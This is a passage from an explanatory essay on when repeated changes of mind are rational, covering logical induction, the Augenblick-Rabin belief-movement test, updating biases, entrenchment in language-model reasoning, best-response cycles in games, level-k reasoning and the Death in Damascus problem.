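The requirement implies that the credence in every statement settles. Suppose the price of some statement fell below 20 cents and rose above 80 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, making more than 60 cents per cycle. The profits would have no limit, which the requirement forbids. The same strategy works for any two prices, however close together, so the price has to converge.

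Garrabrant and colleagues add two details to make the proof work. First, trades have to vary smoothly with the price, because sudden switches between buying and selling can leave no stable price. The trader can buy gradually as the price falls from 30 to 20 cents and sell gradually as it rises from 70 to 80 cents, which still earns at least 40 cents per cycle.

The second is that the trader must limit the risk. A trader who bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit from every batch but risk more each time. If the trader never holds more than one share, they can't be down by more than 30 cents.

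Doob's proof uses the same trade, but there the average profit is zero, which limits the likely number of swings. Logical induction only rules out unlimited profit, so it allows any finite number of swings and has no counterpart to the figure of 1 in 4,096. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the algorithm meets the requirement.

Logical induction has an approximate version of the martingale property. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between the algorithm's current credence and its own expectation of its future credence shrinks to zero over time.

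Some claims might seem to cause endless reversals, such as "tomorrow at 10am you will give this claim a probability below 80%". Anyone confident that this is true makes it false, and anyone confident that it is false makes it true. When the algorithm faces a new such claim each day, its credences approach 80%.

### No deadline and no verdict on values

Nobody can calculate in general how long prices will take to settle. Suppose a program could give, for every provable statement and every price below $1, a deadline after which the statement's price would always be higher. Someone could then test whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, since one of them would eventually turn up. But logicians have shown that no program can decide which statements are provable, so no program can supply the deadlines.

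The algorithm also has no mechanism for choosing which questions to work on, so nobody can direct it to the one that matters for a decision.

Logical induction assigns probabilities to statements in a formal language, and "funding nanotechnology does more good than harm" can't be stated in one until someone defines "good". Garrabrant and colleagues note that the framework could include observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, as well as mathematics. Someone could also add a symbol for a moral claim. The probability assigned to it would settle, because the convergence argument doesn't require anyone to prove the claim true or false. But without some process that reveals moral truths, nothing would make that probability settle on the right answer.

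### When the list of possibilities is incomplete

Someone can follow Bayes' rule and still swing between conclusions forever if none of the hypotheses they consider is true. Suppose they are certain that a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and give each possibility a credence of 0.5. The coin is actually fair. Whenever heads lead by two, their credence in the first possibility is 0.84, and whenever tails lead by two, it is 0.16. A fair coin produces both leads infinitely often, so their credence never settles, even though they would have given endless swings a probability of zero beforehand.

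Adding the fair coin to the list would solve this problem, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much credence to give a possibility someone has only just thought of. The resulting change in credence isn't an update on evidence the person had already allowed for, so its average need not be zero. Doob's theorem applies once the person stops adding possibilities, but it doesn't rule out endless large swings if they never stop.

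Logical induction doesn't cover this case either. The algorithm finds new patterns by working through every efficient method of detecting them, but its language is fixed from the start, and it assigns no probability to a claim that the language can't express. Neither theorem therefore guarantees that a reasoner whose concepts keep growing will settle.

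## Testing for too much change of mind

The limit on large swings applies to a credence that moves back and forth between two fixed levels, but few real records follow that pattern. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) devised a test that works on any series of credences. It compares how much a credence has moved with how much the person's uncertainty has fallen.

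If the credences are p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, then

belief movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)

The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and zero when the person is certain either way. For a consistent reasoner, movement equals uncertainty reduction on average, whatever the evidence is about and however it arrives.

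To see why, take a single step from p to q. Multiplying out the brackets gives

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The reasoner knows p before the step, and q equals p on average because today's credence is the average of tomorrow's possible credences. The right-hand side therefore averages zero. The same is true of every later step, so the total also averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads. Their credence starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16.

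Squaring the changes is essential because a consistent reasoner's credence can travel any total distance if it takes enough small steps. A hundred steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 1 but add only 0.01 to the movement.

### Applying the test to a ladder

Suppose someone's credence that an action does good starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8, and then flips six times between 0.8 and 0.2. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, so the first step adds 0.09 and each flip adds 0.36, for a total of 2.25. A consistent reasoner who starts at 0.5 has an initial uncertainty of 0.25, so their movement averages at most 0.25, even if they eventually learn the answer.

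A single record can exceed the average by luck. The simplest limit on how often this happens relies on movement never being negative. If more than 5% of records had a movement above 5, those records alone would push the average above 0.25, so the chance of a movement above 5 is at most 5%.

That crude argument is easy to improve. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever reaching a movement of 2 is at most 1/8. One step adds at most 1, so a record that has just reached 2 is no higher than 3 and must gain at least 1 more to reach 4. The movement still to come averages at most 0.25, so at most a quarter of these records reach 4. The chance of reaching 4 is therefore at most 1/32, or about 3%. Augenblick and Rabin use a longer argument of this kind in their 2019 working paper to lower the 5% cut-off to 2.07.

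| 5% cut-off for movement | Basis | Flips needed between 0.8 and 0.2 | Flips needed between 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The average alone | 14 | 500 |
| 2.69 | The average and a limit on the variance | 8 | 269 |
| 2.07 | Step-by-step argument | 6 | 207 |
| 1.31 | Numerical search, not proved | 4 | 131 |

Six flips between 0.8 and 0.2 are just enough to fail the test at the sharpest proved cut-off. Six flips between 0.55 and 0.45 produce a movement of only 0.0625, which is no cause for concern.

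The swing limit is a much stricter test of the first record, since it puts the chance of six such flips at no more than 1 in 4,096. But that figure holds only if someone chose the levels 0.2 and 0.8 before looking at the record, a choice the movement test doesn't require.

All of these cut-offs allow for even the strangest sequence of evidence, and ordinary evidence produces much less movement. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a reasoner who receives many independent signals, each right three quarters of the time. Movement exceeded about 0.65 in 5% of the records and 2.07 in fewer than 0.1%.

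A single record can show too much movement, but detecting too little takes many records. Suppose a consistent reasoner is following a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises the reasoner's credence slightly. If no gaffe ever comes, the record could look nearly the same as a climb from 0.5 to 1 in a hundred equal steps, which has a movement of only 0.0025 and looks like stubbornness. Across 200 questions that start at 0.5 and end in certainty, a consistent reasoner's expected total movement is 50, and the total has at least a 95% chance of lying between 14.6 and 85.4.

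### Estimates of value can swing further

Many people on a deliberation ladder track an action's expected value instead of a credence. The test does not apply directly to expected values, because a consistent reasoner's estimates can follow any path. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for every sequence of estimates, some possible source of evidence would make that sequence almost certain.

Suppose an estimate is +1, and the next argument has a 0.2% chance of raising it to 1,000 and otherwise lowers it to −1. The average is still about +1, so the estimate is consistent. If an estimate of −1 likewise has a 0.2% chance of falling to −1,000 and otherwise returns to +1, there is about a 98% chance that the estimate will change sign ten times in a row. Someone who defends their reversals this way has to believe in those rare, enormous outcomes, and others can ask what they are.

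An estimate, unlike a credence, has no built-in scale, so someone has to state the variance of the person's uncertainty or at least set bounds on the outcome. If the true value lies between −10 and 10 and the estimate starts at zero, the variance is at most 100, and the squared movements add up to at most 100 on average. A change from +1 to −1 adds 4 to that total, so 25 such changes would be unremarkable. If the true value lies between −2 and 2, the limit is 4, and a single such change reaches that limit.

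Converting the estimate into a credence shows the same thing. If the uncertainty is a bell curve with a spread of 10, an estimate of +1 implies a credence of 0.54 that the action does good, and an estimate of −1 implies 0.46. Each reversal adds about 0.006 to the belief movement, so it would take more than 300 reversals to reach 2.07. If the spread is 1, the credence goes from 0.84 to 0.16, and five reversals are enough. Someone who reports only that their best guess has changed sign again has therefore given almost no evidence of inconsistency.

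### Forecasters, baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting project in which 3,408 volunteers gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise them at any time. With 593,218 forecasts, they didn't need worst-case cut-offs. They could average the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over all the forecasts and check whether the average differed from zero.

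The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors also add movement, because an error in one report is usually gone by the next. But to explain the whole excess, the errors in reports near 0.5 would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which seems too large for careless typing.

The tendency was a stable trait. People whose credences moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. Two people can therefore hear the same arguments and report very different numbers of reversals because one habitually changes their mind too much. The project paid volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

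The baseball website Fangraphs showed the opposite error. Its algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, mainly from how often teams in similar situations won in the past. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. One possible reason is that the sport has changed. If teams with a certain late lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the algorithm will keep giving them 90% until the game ends.

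In Betfair betting data from nearly 300,000 sporting events, the odds moved 4.6% too much. When Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, the excess fell to 1.2%. Prices combine many people's opinions, so individual overreactions may partly cancel out. The overall figure also combines opposite errors, since the odds moved too much early in a game and too little near the end.

The baseball algorithm failed the test but was well calibrated, meaning that teams it gave a 70% chance won about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated while making much worse errors, such as always believing the last argument they heard. Someone who receives a series of signals, each right three quarters of the time, and forgets all but the latest will always report 75% confidence in whatever that signal suggests, and will be right 75% of the time. Yet after 20 signals, they will have changed sides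 about seven times on average, with a total movement of about 1.8.

### Biases that add reversals

Augenblick and Rabin describe four common biases with one formula. It uses odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a credence p, so a credence of 0.2 means odds of 1/4. An argument's strength is the number by which it should multiply the odds.

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the argument)^β

A consistent reasoner has α = β = 1. Someone with base-rate neglect gives too little weight to what they believed before and has α below 1, while someone with confirmation bias has α above 1. Someone who overreacts to new evidence has β above 1, and someone who underreacts has β below 1. The table starts from a credence of 0.2 and an argument that should multiply or divide the odds by 4.

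| Reasoner | Credence after an argument in favor | After an argument against | Movement compared with uncertainty reduction | Confidence after many arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.50 | 0.06 | Equal | Right |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 0.67 | 0.11 | Too high | Too low |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 0.80 | 0.02 | Too high | Too high |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 0.33 | 0.11 | Too low | Too low |
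| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Too low | Too high |

Both base-rate neglect and overreaction produce excess movement, but only base-rate neglect adds reversals. For someone who starts at 0.5, overreaction multiplies the log odds by a constant. This makes every swing larger but keeps the credence on the same side of 0.5, so an overreactor changes sides exactly when a consistent reasoner would. With base-rate neglect, earlier arguments lose weight as new ones arrive. If α is ½ or less and all the arguments are equally strong, every argument against the current conclusion reverses it, even after a hundred arguments in its favor.

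Mild neglect is enough to cause a lot of movement. In simulations with 20 signals, each right three quarters of the time, an α of 0.75 led to 2.4 times as much movement as uncertainty reduction, while a β of 1.25 led to only 1.27 times as much. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) finds that the beliefs of a person with this bias never settle, because they keep following the latest signals. Supporting evidence can even weaken a belief. Someone with a credence of 0.9 has odds of 9, and with α = ½ these shrink to 3. An argument in favor that doubles the odds then raises them only to 6, a credence of 0.86.

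The last column of the table suggests how to tell the two biases apart on a ladder. If the person keeps changing sides and is never very confident, old arguments are probably losing their influence. If they become nearly certain after each rung, they are probably overreacting. Consistent reasoners can also show either pattern for a while, so a short ladder is only weak evidence of bias.

Confirmation bias usually prevents reversals, but it can cause a single large one. Someone who has grown increasingly certain of a false claim has to move their probability for it from near 1 to near 0 if the truth comes out. If the question is never settled, this correction never happens, and the person looks steady despite being wrong.

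A fifth pattern is to overreact to each argument and then correct the mistake when the next one arrives. Checking whether each change tends to undo the one before is a better test for this pattern than the movement test, which measures drift towards 0.5. For the four biases in the table, however, the movement test is more sensitive. With 100 simulated records, it detected mild overreaction 62% of the time, compared with 14% for the other test. With only ten records, the movement test detected it 10% of the time, so a mild bias is unlikely to show up in a handful of ladders.

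### Weak arguments and vivid details

Whether people overreact depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 participants about two decks of cards with different mixtures of suits, showed them one card, and asked which deck it came from. Depending on the mixtures, the card was anything from nearly worthless to almost decisive evidence. Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were.

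The results fit the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the logarithm of the number by which the signal should multiply the odds. A signal that should raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.52 raises it to about 0.53, while one that should raise it to 0.95 raises it only to 0.88. The switch comes at signals that justify a credence of 0.64. Most earlier experiments used stronger signals than that, which explains why they usually found underreaction.

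Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they assume it is moderate. The same pattern appeared when they asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances as an imaginary game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to those in the fourth. Prices for options on the S&P 500 share index also moved too much when the outcome was months away, but not in the last two weeks.

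This research predicts that people will give too much weight to weak arguments, which make up most rungs on a ladder about the distant future, and too little to a rare decisive one. A ladder may therefore have too many reversals early on and then fail to end when it should. People may also look for the wrong kind of argument. In a March 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues reported that participants who could pay for signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

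The prediction assumes that people know which way an argument points. When they are unsure of its direction as well as its strength, the same theory predicts that they will generally react too little. On the hardware ladder, an abrupt transition would fairly clearly be dangerous, but it is much less clear whether an earlier AGI would make the transition more or less abrupt.

Details that are not evidence can also weaken a verdict. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave participants ten rounds of clues about which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Each round's clue had a 45% chance of implicating the real thief, a 30% chance of implicating the other suspect, and a 25% chance of mentioning neither. The participants knew these figures, so they knew the third kind of clue was worthless.

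These irrelevant clues nevertheless pulled participants' credences back towards 0.5, even when earlier clues had moved them far from it. The effect was weaker when participants faced the same problem with colored balls drawn from urns. It disappeared when the story still involved thefts but participants saw a message saying there was no new clue instead of an irrelevant one. The effect therefore came from combining the story with irrelevant details, not from the story alone.

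The movement test measures drift towards 0.5. If an irrelevant detail lowers a credence from 0.8 to 0.7, it adds 0.01 of movement and increases uncertainty by 0.05, for an excess of 0.06. The drop also makes the next reversal easier. Each real clue in this experiment should multiply or divide the odds by 1.5, so it takes four opposing clues to bring a credence below 0.5 from 0.8, but only three from 0.7. Albertazzi and colleagues used simulations to show that people affected this way need more evidence before they are confident enough to act.

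Arguments about the far future often come as stories, with a named technology, a villain and a sequence of events. In the experiment, participants knew from the instructions which details were irrelevant. Readers of a scenario about nanotechnology have no such instructions, and some of the details may be real evidence, so the effect on readers could be larger or smaller than in the experiment.

### Language models

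An AI language model that reasons step by step also produces a series of opinions, so it can be given the same kind of test. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from an online debating forum, and judged whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a conclusion at each stage, on a scale from 0 to 1.

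The score is the slope M in

change in credence = M × starting credence + constant + error

A consistent reasoner has a slope of zero, because the starting credence gives no information about the direction of the next change. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. If the changes average zero, the difference used in the movement test, average movement minus uncertainty reduction, equals −2 × M × (the variance of the starting credences), where M is the slope. A positive slope therefore means too little movement.

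The models had positive scores in 51 of the 54 set-ups that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Their problem was that they became more and more attached to their first impression, not that they kept changing sides. The average score was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for the papers and 0.10 for the contested opinions. With a slope of 0.10 and a neutral point of 0.5, a credence of 0.8 would rise by 0.03 at the next step without any new reason. Telling the models to think critically only lowered the overall average from 0.075 to 0.072.

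On forecasting questions, He and colleagues found that set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. The link held after they allowed for the model, the prompt and the style of reasoning. They did not find it for the scientific papers, where the answer treated as correct was a committee's opinion.

They also had two copies of a model argue opposite sides. This removed the entrenchment on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. But looking for objections does not reliably remove entrenchment, since it did not help on the other questions, and on the papers the scores were mostly higher than with ordinary reasoning.

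Some of the effect may come from how models write. A model that opens cautiously and closes firmly gets a positive score even if its real confidence never changed. Random rating errors cannot explain the result because they lower the score, since an opening rating that is too high by accident tends to be followed by a fall. Newer models have since replaced all six, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. For the models they tested, a long chain of reasoning that ends where it began is weak evidence that the conclusion has survived scrutiny.

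### Ladders without recorded credences

The movement test requires credences, but most published ladders give only a verdict after each argument, so the test can't be applied to them. Bostrom's voting ladder has nine reversals, but the text doesn't show how far the credence moved at each one. If the credences had alternated between 0.51 and 0.49, the movement would be about 0.004, whereas alternating between 0.9 and 0.1 would give 5.92, which is beyond even the crudest cut-off.

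Filling in the credences from memory does not solve the problem, because people remember the turning points. Suppose a credence rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in six steps of 0.1. The real movement was 0.06, but someone who recalls only the low and high points will calculate 0.36. Recording credences only occasionally does no harm if people choose the occasions without knowing what comes next, but choosing the peaks and troughs afterwards makes a consistent reasoner look inconsistent.

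Choosing which question to report has a similar effect. Someone who thinks about 20 questions and writes up the one with the most dramatic reversals has up to a 64% chance of exceeding a 5% cut-off at least once, even if their reasoning is faultless. Excess movement may also come from encountering a possibility the person had not considered, which is not an error in weighing evidence.

Passing the test doesn't prove good judgment either. A consistent person with a badly mistaken picture of the world will pass, and so will someone who ignores half of the evidence. The test also misses every error made in moving away from a credence of exactly 0.5, where the first rung of many ladders starts, because the factor 2p − 1 is then zero.

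To test their own reasoning, people would have to write down a credence after each argument, before looking for the next. They would have to do this for every question they consider, including those where they never change sides. Augenblick and Rabin recommend averaging only when the total movement is at least 3. For a consistent reasoner, a question that starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty adds 0.25 to that total on average, so the test would need about a dozen such questions. Questions about whether a technology does more good than harm seldom end in certainty, so a test based on them would need many more.

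## Reasoning about rivals' responses: when it settles and when it cycles

A conclusion can also keep reversing when nobody has found new evidence, thought of a new argument or made a mistake. Someone might reason, "They will expect me to do this, so I should do the opposite." A rival can reason the same way, and then the first person can do so again. The reversals can continue indefinitely because each one repeats the same step, which adds no information about the world.

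On the ladders about hardware and growth, someone on the seventh rung had at least considered more than someone on the second. In a chain of expected responses, the seventh rung adds no new consideration, so stopping there is no better justified than stopping at any other rung.

A best response is the action that does best given what the other side is expected to do. The reasoner needs a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Neither side can then gain by changing its choice alone. Any policy that depends on a rival's reaction, such as chip export controls, raises the question of whether an equilibrium exists and whether the two sides will reach it.

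### Chains that settle and chains that spread

Suppose two rivals each decide how many factories to build, and each one's best response is

10 − b × (the other's number)

where b measures how strongly each reacts to the other. If b is 0.5 and someone starts by assuming that the rival builds none, the best responses go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.67. At that point the choices fit, because 10 − 0.5 × 6.67 = 6.67. Each step overshoots this point but halves the distance to it. If the question is whether to build more than six factories, the answers are yes, no, yes, yes, and then yes forever.

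If b is 1.2, the choices fit each other at about 4.55, but each step multiplies the distance from that point by 1.2. The chain goes 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9, and the swings keep growing. In general, the chain settles only if b is below 1. But solving x = 10 − bx gives the point directly, as 10 ÷ (1 + b), so the point exists even when the chain never settles.

Because neither side can build fewer than zero factories, the chain with b = 1.2 stops as soon as one side builds ten and the other none, which is also an equilibrium. Which side builds ten depends on whose choice the chain started from. If each rival starts by assuming the other will build none, both build ten, and each then wishes it had built none.

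### Matching pennies

In some games, every pair of definite choices leaves at least one player wanting to switch. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins a dollar if they differ. If the matcher plans to show heads, the opponent should show tails, so the matcher should switch to tails. The opponent should then switch to heads, and the matcher should go back to heads. The reasoning repeats every four steps, so carrying it further never settles what either player should show.

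In equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails at random with equal probability. Each then wins half the time whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to change. The chain can't reach this equilibrium because every step in it is a definite choice of heads or tails.

The best mixture can be uneven. Suppose the matcher wins $3 when both coins show heads, and all other payments stay at $1. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the matcher's average winnings are 3q − (1 − q) from heads and (1 − q) − q from tails. These are equal when q is one third. The same calculation for the opponent shows that the matcher should also show heads a third of the time, even though heads offers the bigger prize. If the matcher showed heads more often, the opponent would do better by always showing tails.

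### Learning from a rival's record

Players who meet repeatedly can respond to what a rival has done. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to how often the other has made each choice in the past. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way for computers to find equilibria.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the frequencies of the other's past choices, works in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the first player chooses at random with the frequencies of their own past choices, they guarantee themselves at least a certain average payoff. The second player's frequencies likewise set an upper limit on the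 average payoff the first can get. Robinson showed that these two bounds approach the same number, the value of the game.

The proof works up from smaller games to larger ones by cutting the history of play into blocks of equal length. If some option is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which Robinson has already shown that the gap between floor and ceiling grows slowly. If every option is a best response at some point in the block, the options' running totals can't be far apart at the end, so the gap is small.

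In matching pennies, players who follow this rule still switch between heads and tails forever. But each run of heads or tails becomes a smaller part of the record, so the frequencies approach one half. Convergence can be very slow in larger games. Daskalakis and Pan found a game with n options for each player in which the error after t rounds shrinks only as 1/t^(1/n) for some ways of breaking ties. With ten options, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many rounds.

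Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play also converges in potential games. In these games, a single number rises whenever any player improves their own payoff by changing their choice. An example is two allies who both want to use the same radio frequency. With finitely many options, the number can't rise forever, so if the players take turns improving their choices, they must eventually stop.

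Shapley found a game in 1964 in which fictitious play never converges. In one version, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player wins by matching the second. The second wins by picking the number below the first player's, with 3 counting as the number below 1. If both start at 1, the second player eventually moves to 3 and the first follows, then the second moves to 2 and the first follows, and so on. Each run lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up a large part of the record. Each number's share of the record therefore keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at the equilibrium of one third.

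Simple learning rules reach equilibrium only in special classes of games, as Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo note in *Dynamics in near potential games*. But people may come closer to equilibrium than these rules predict. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, pairs of people repeatedly played games inspired by Shapley's. Their choices cycled strongly, but their average play was close to equilibrium, even in a game where theory predicted unstable learning.

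Endless changes can also be harmless. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some zero-sum games, fictitious play approaches a range of equilibria but never settles on one. In one such game, the first player wins $1 if both players pick the same one of two options, but the second player can instead pay 25 cents to avoid the contest. Paying is the second player's best response as long as the first player picks each option at least a quarter of the time. The first player's frequencies keep drifting, but any frequencies in that range guarantee the first player the same 25 cents.

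### How far people reason

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) measured how many steps of reasoning people take. In each session, 15 to 18 people chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever chose the number closest to p times the average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. Each group played four rounds. Nagel set p at 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three.

When p is 2/3, a player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and should choose about 33. A player who expects everyone to reason that far should choose 22, and the next steps are 15 and 10. The chain approaches zero, which is the only equilibrium. It never changes direction, but like the other chains it repeats a single step.

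The average first-round choice was 27 when p was 1/2, 37 when it was 2/3 and 60 when it was 4/3. Nobody chose zero when p was below 1. In those sessions, almost half the choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning from 50, and at most 10% were at three or more steps.

Choices moved towards equilibrium in later rounds. In one group with p at 2/3, the median fell from 33 to 10. But people were not reasoning further, because the most common depth was still two steps when counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50. A simple rule of adjustment explained the changes better. If someone's choice had been too high a fraction of the previous average, they usually chose a lower fraction next time, and if it had been too low, a higher one. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule.

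### One step beyond the others

When p was 2/3, the winning number in the first round was about 25, roughly two steps from 50. Anyone who had reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to people who had reasoned through fewer steps. If everyone else stops after k steps, the best choice is at step k + 1, because a player who goes further is responding to reasoning that the others haven't done.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, allow for people who stop at different points. Those who take no steps choose at random. Everyone else gives the best response to a mixture of people who take fewer steps than they do, whose relative numbers they know. The share of people who take k steps is

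e^−τ × τ^k ÷ k!

where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22% take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more.

In the guessing game where the target is two thirds of the average choice, people who take no steps of reasoning choose 50 on average, and those who take one to four steps choose 33.3, 26.7, 23.9 and 22.8. With further steps, choices approach 22.3 rather than zero, because even the deepest thinkers know that many people stopped early. The average of all the choices is 33.5, so the target is 22.3, which matches the deepest thinkers' choice.

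Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from 24 sets of guessing-game results, with a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.3. Values between 1 and 2 also explained results from nearly 100 games of various kinds. In the guessing game, τ was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. The best number to choose was therefore about 25 among the executives and 13 among the game theorists.

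They also calculated how much someone would gain by using each theory to predict the other players. Across five sets of experiments, a person using their model would have achieved between 17% and 71% of the largest possible gain over what participants earned. A person who assumed that everyone plays the equilibrium would have achieved at most 39%, and in one set would have earned less than the participants did.

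This approach can also end a chain that reverses at every step. Suppose a large group of firms is deciding whether to enter a market, and entrants make money only if no more than a third of the group enters. A manager who expects the others to choose at random expects half of them to enter, so she stays out. A manager who expects everyone else to reason that way expects an empty market, so she enters. One who expects everyone else to reason a step further expects a crowd and stays out, and the decision keeps reversing with each further step, forever.

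These reversals happen because each manager assumes that all the others are exactly one step behind. If managers instead expect others to take varying numbers of steps, with τ at 1.5, a manager who takes two steps expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to stay out. Half of the random choosers would enter, so this manager expects 20% to enter and does so as well. A manager who takes three steps expects 45% to enter and stays out, as do all those who take more steps. In total, 36% enter, only slightly more than the market can hold.

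In experiments with such games, the number of entrants closely follows the size of the market, even though the players can't communicate. Daniel Kahneman wrote of his own pilot experiments that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In the model, this happens because the choices of people who stop at different rungs partly offset each other.

Limited reasoning matters more when people want to match one another. Camerer and colleagues discuss a pricing experiment in which the equilibrium prices were 11 for some players and 14 for others. When players earned more by pricing high while others priced low, the median prices were 11 and 14. When they earned more by matching the others' prices, the medians were 21 and 22.5, because a player who expects others to price above equilibrium then does best by doing the same.

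A later experiment, *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009), gave the model mixed support. In some games, people did underestimate how well others respond to incentives. But they also chose partly at random, favoring better options without always taking the best one. Camerer and colleagues instead assume that everyone who thinks at all takes the best option.

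### Tests on language models

Language models seem to have typical depths of reasoning too. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that among models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), larger models took more steps of reasoning in the guessing game. A model with 32 billion parameters always chose the same number. None of the models changed its depth in response to the other players. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training associated with that type of game. These models are small by current standards, so the leading models may behave differently.

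In many games, a player's depth of reasoning is hard to infer from their choices. In matching pennies, if both players start by assuming the other will show heads, a player who takes five steps of reasoning makes the same choice as one who takes a single step. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by using games in which every depth leads to a different choice. It also compares the depth of a model's written reasoning with the depth its choice implies.

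### Death in Damascus

A person deciding alone can get into the same kind of loop if their choice is evidence about something that affects the outcome. In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper illustrated this with an old story, which Armendt (2019) reproduces in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

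In the philosophers' version, Death wrote the name of a city in his appointment book weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man would be tomorrow. If the man is in that city tomorrow, he dies. He follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause, and nothing he does now can change the book. If he thinks the book says Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he should think the book probably says Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus, and so on.

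Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, and his credence that he will go to Aleppo is x. His credence that the book says Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which gives

chance of surviving in Aleppo = 0.9 − 0.8x

chance of surviving in Damascus = 0.1 + 0.8x

If x is 0.2, the chance is 74% in Aleppo and 26% in Damascus. If x is 0.8, these figures are reversed. The two cities are equally good only when x is 0.5.

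The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as people repeatedly adjusting their credences about what they will do. When an option looks better than what they currently expect, they become more confident that they will choose it. For example, at each step the man might change x by k times Aleppo's advantage in the chance of survival. If k is 1 and x starts at 0.2, it goes to 0.68, 0.39, 0.56 and 0.46, and settles at 0.5. If k is 0.25, it rises to 0.5 without overshooting. If k is 1.5, the swings grow until he alternates between being certain he will go and being certain he will stay.

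The arithmetic is the same as in the factory example. Each adjustment multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1 − 1.6k, so the process settles only if that number is between −1 and 1. Armendt notes that in this problem, continuous adjustment always reaches equilibrium. Adjustment in separate steps can oscillate, but it also settles if the man responds less strongly over time.

### Should the reasoner settle at the equilibrium?

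The philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational person would be at the equilibrium from the start, since such a person would never have the wrong credences. A similar argument uses the rule that today's credence should equal the average of the credences one might have tomorrow, weighted by their probability. At any value of x other than 0.5, the man can predict how his credence will change next, so he should change it now.

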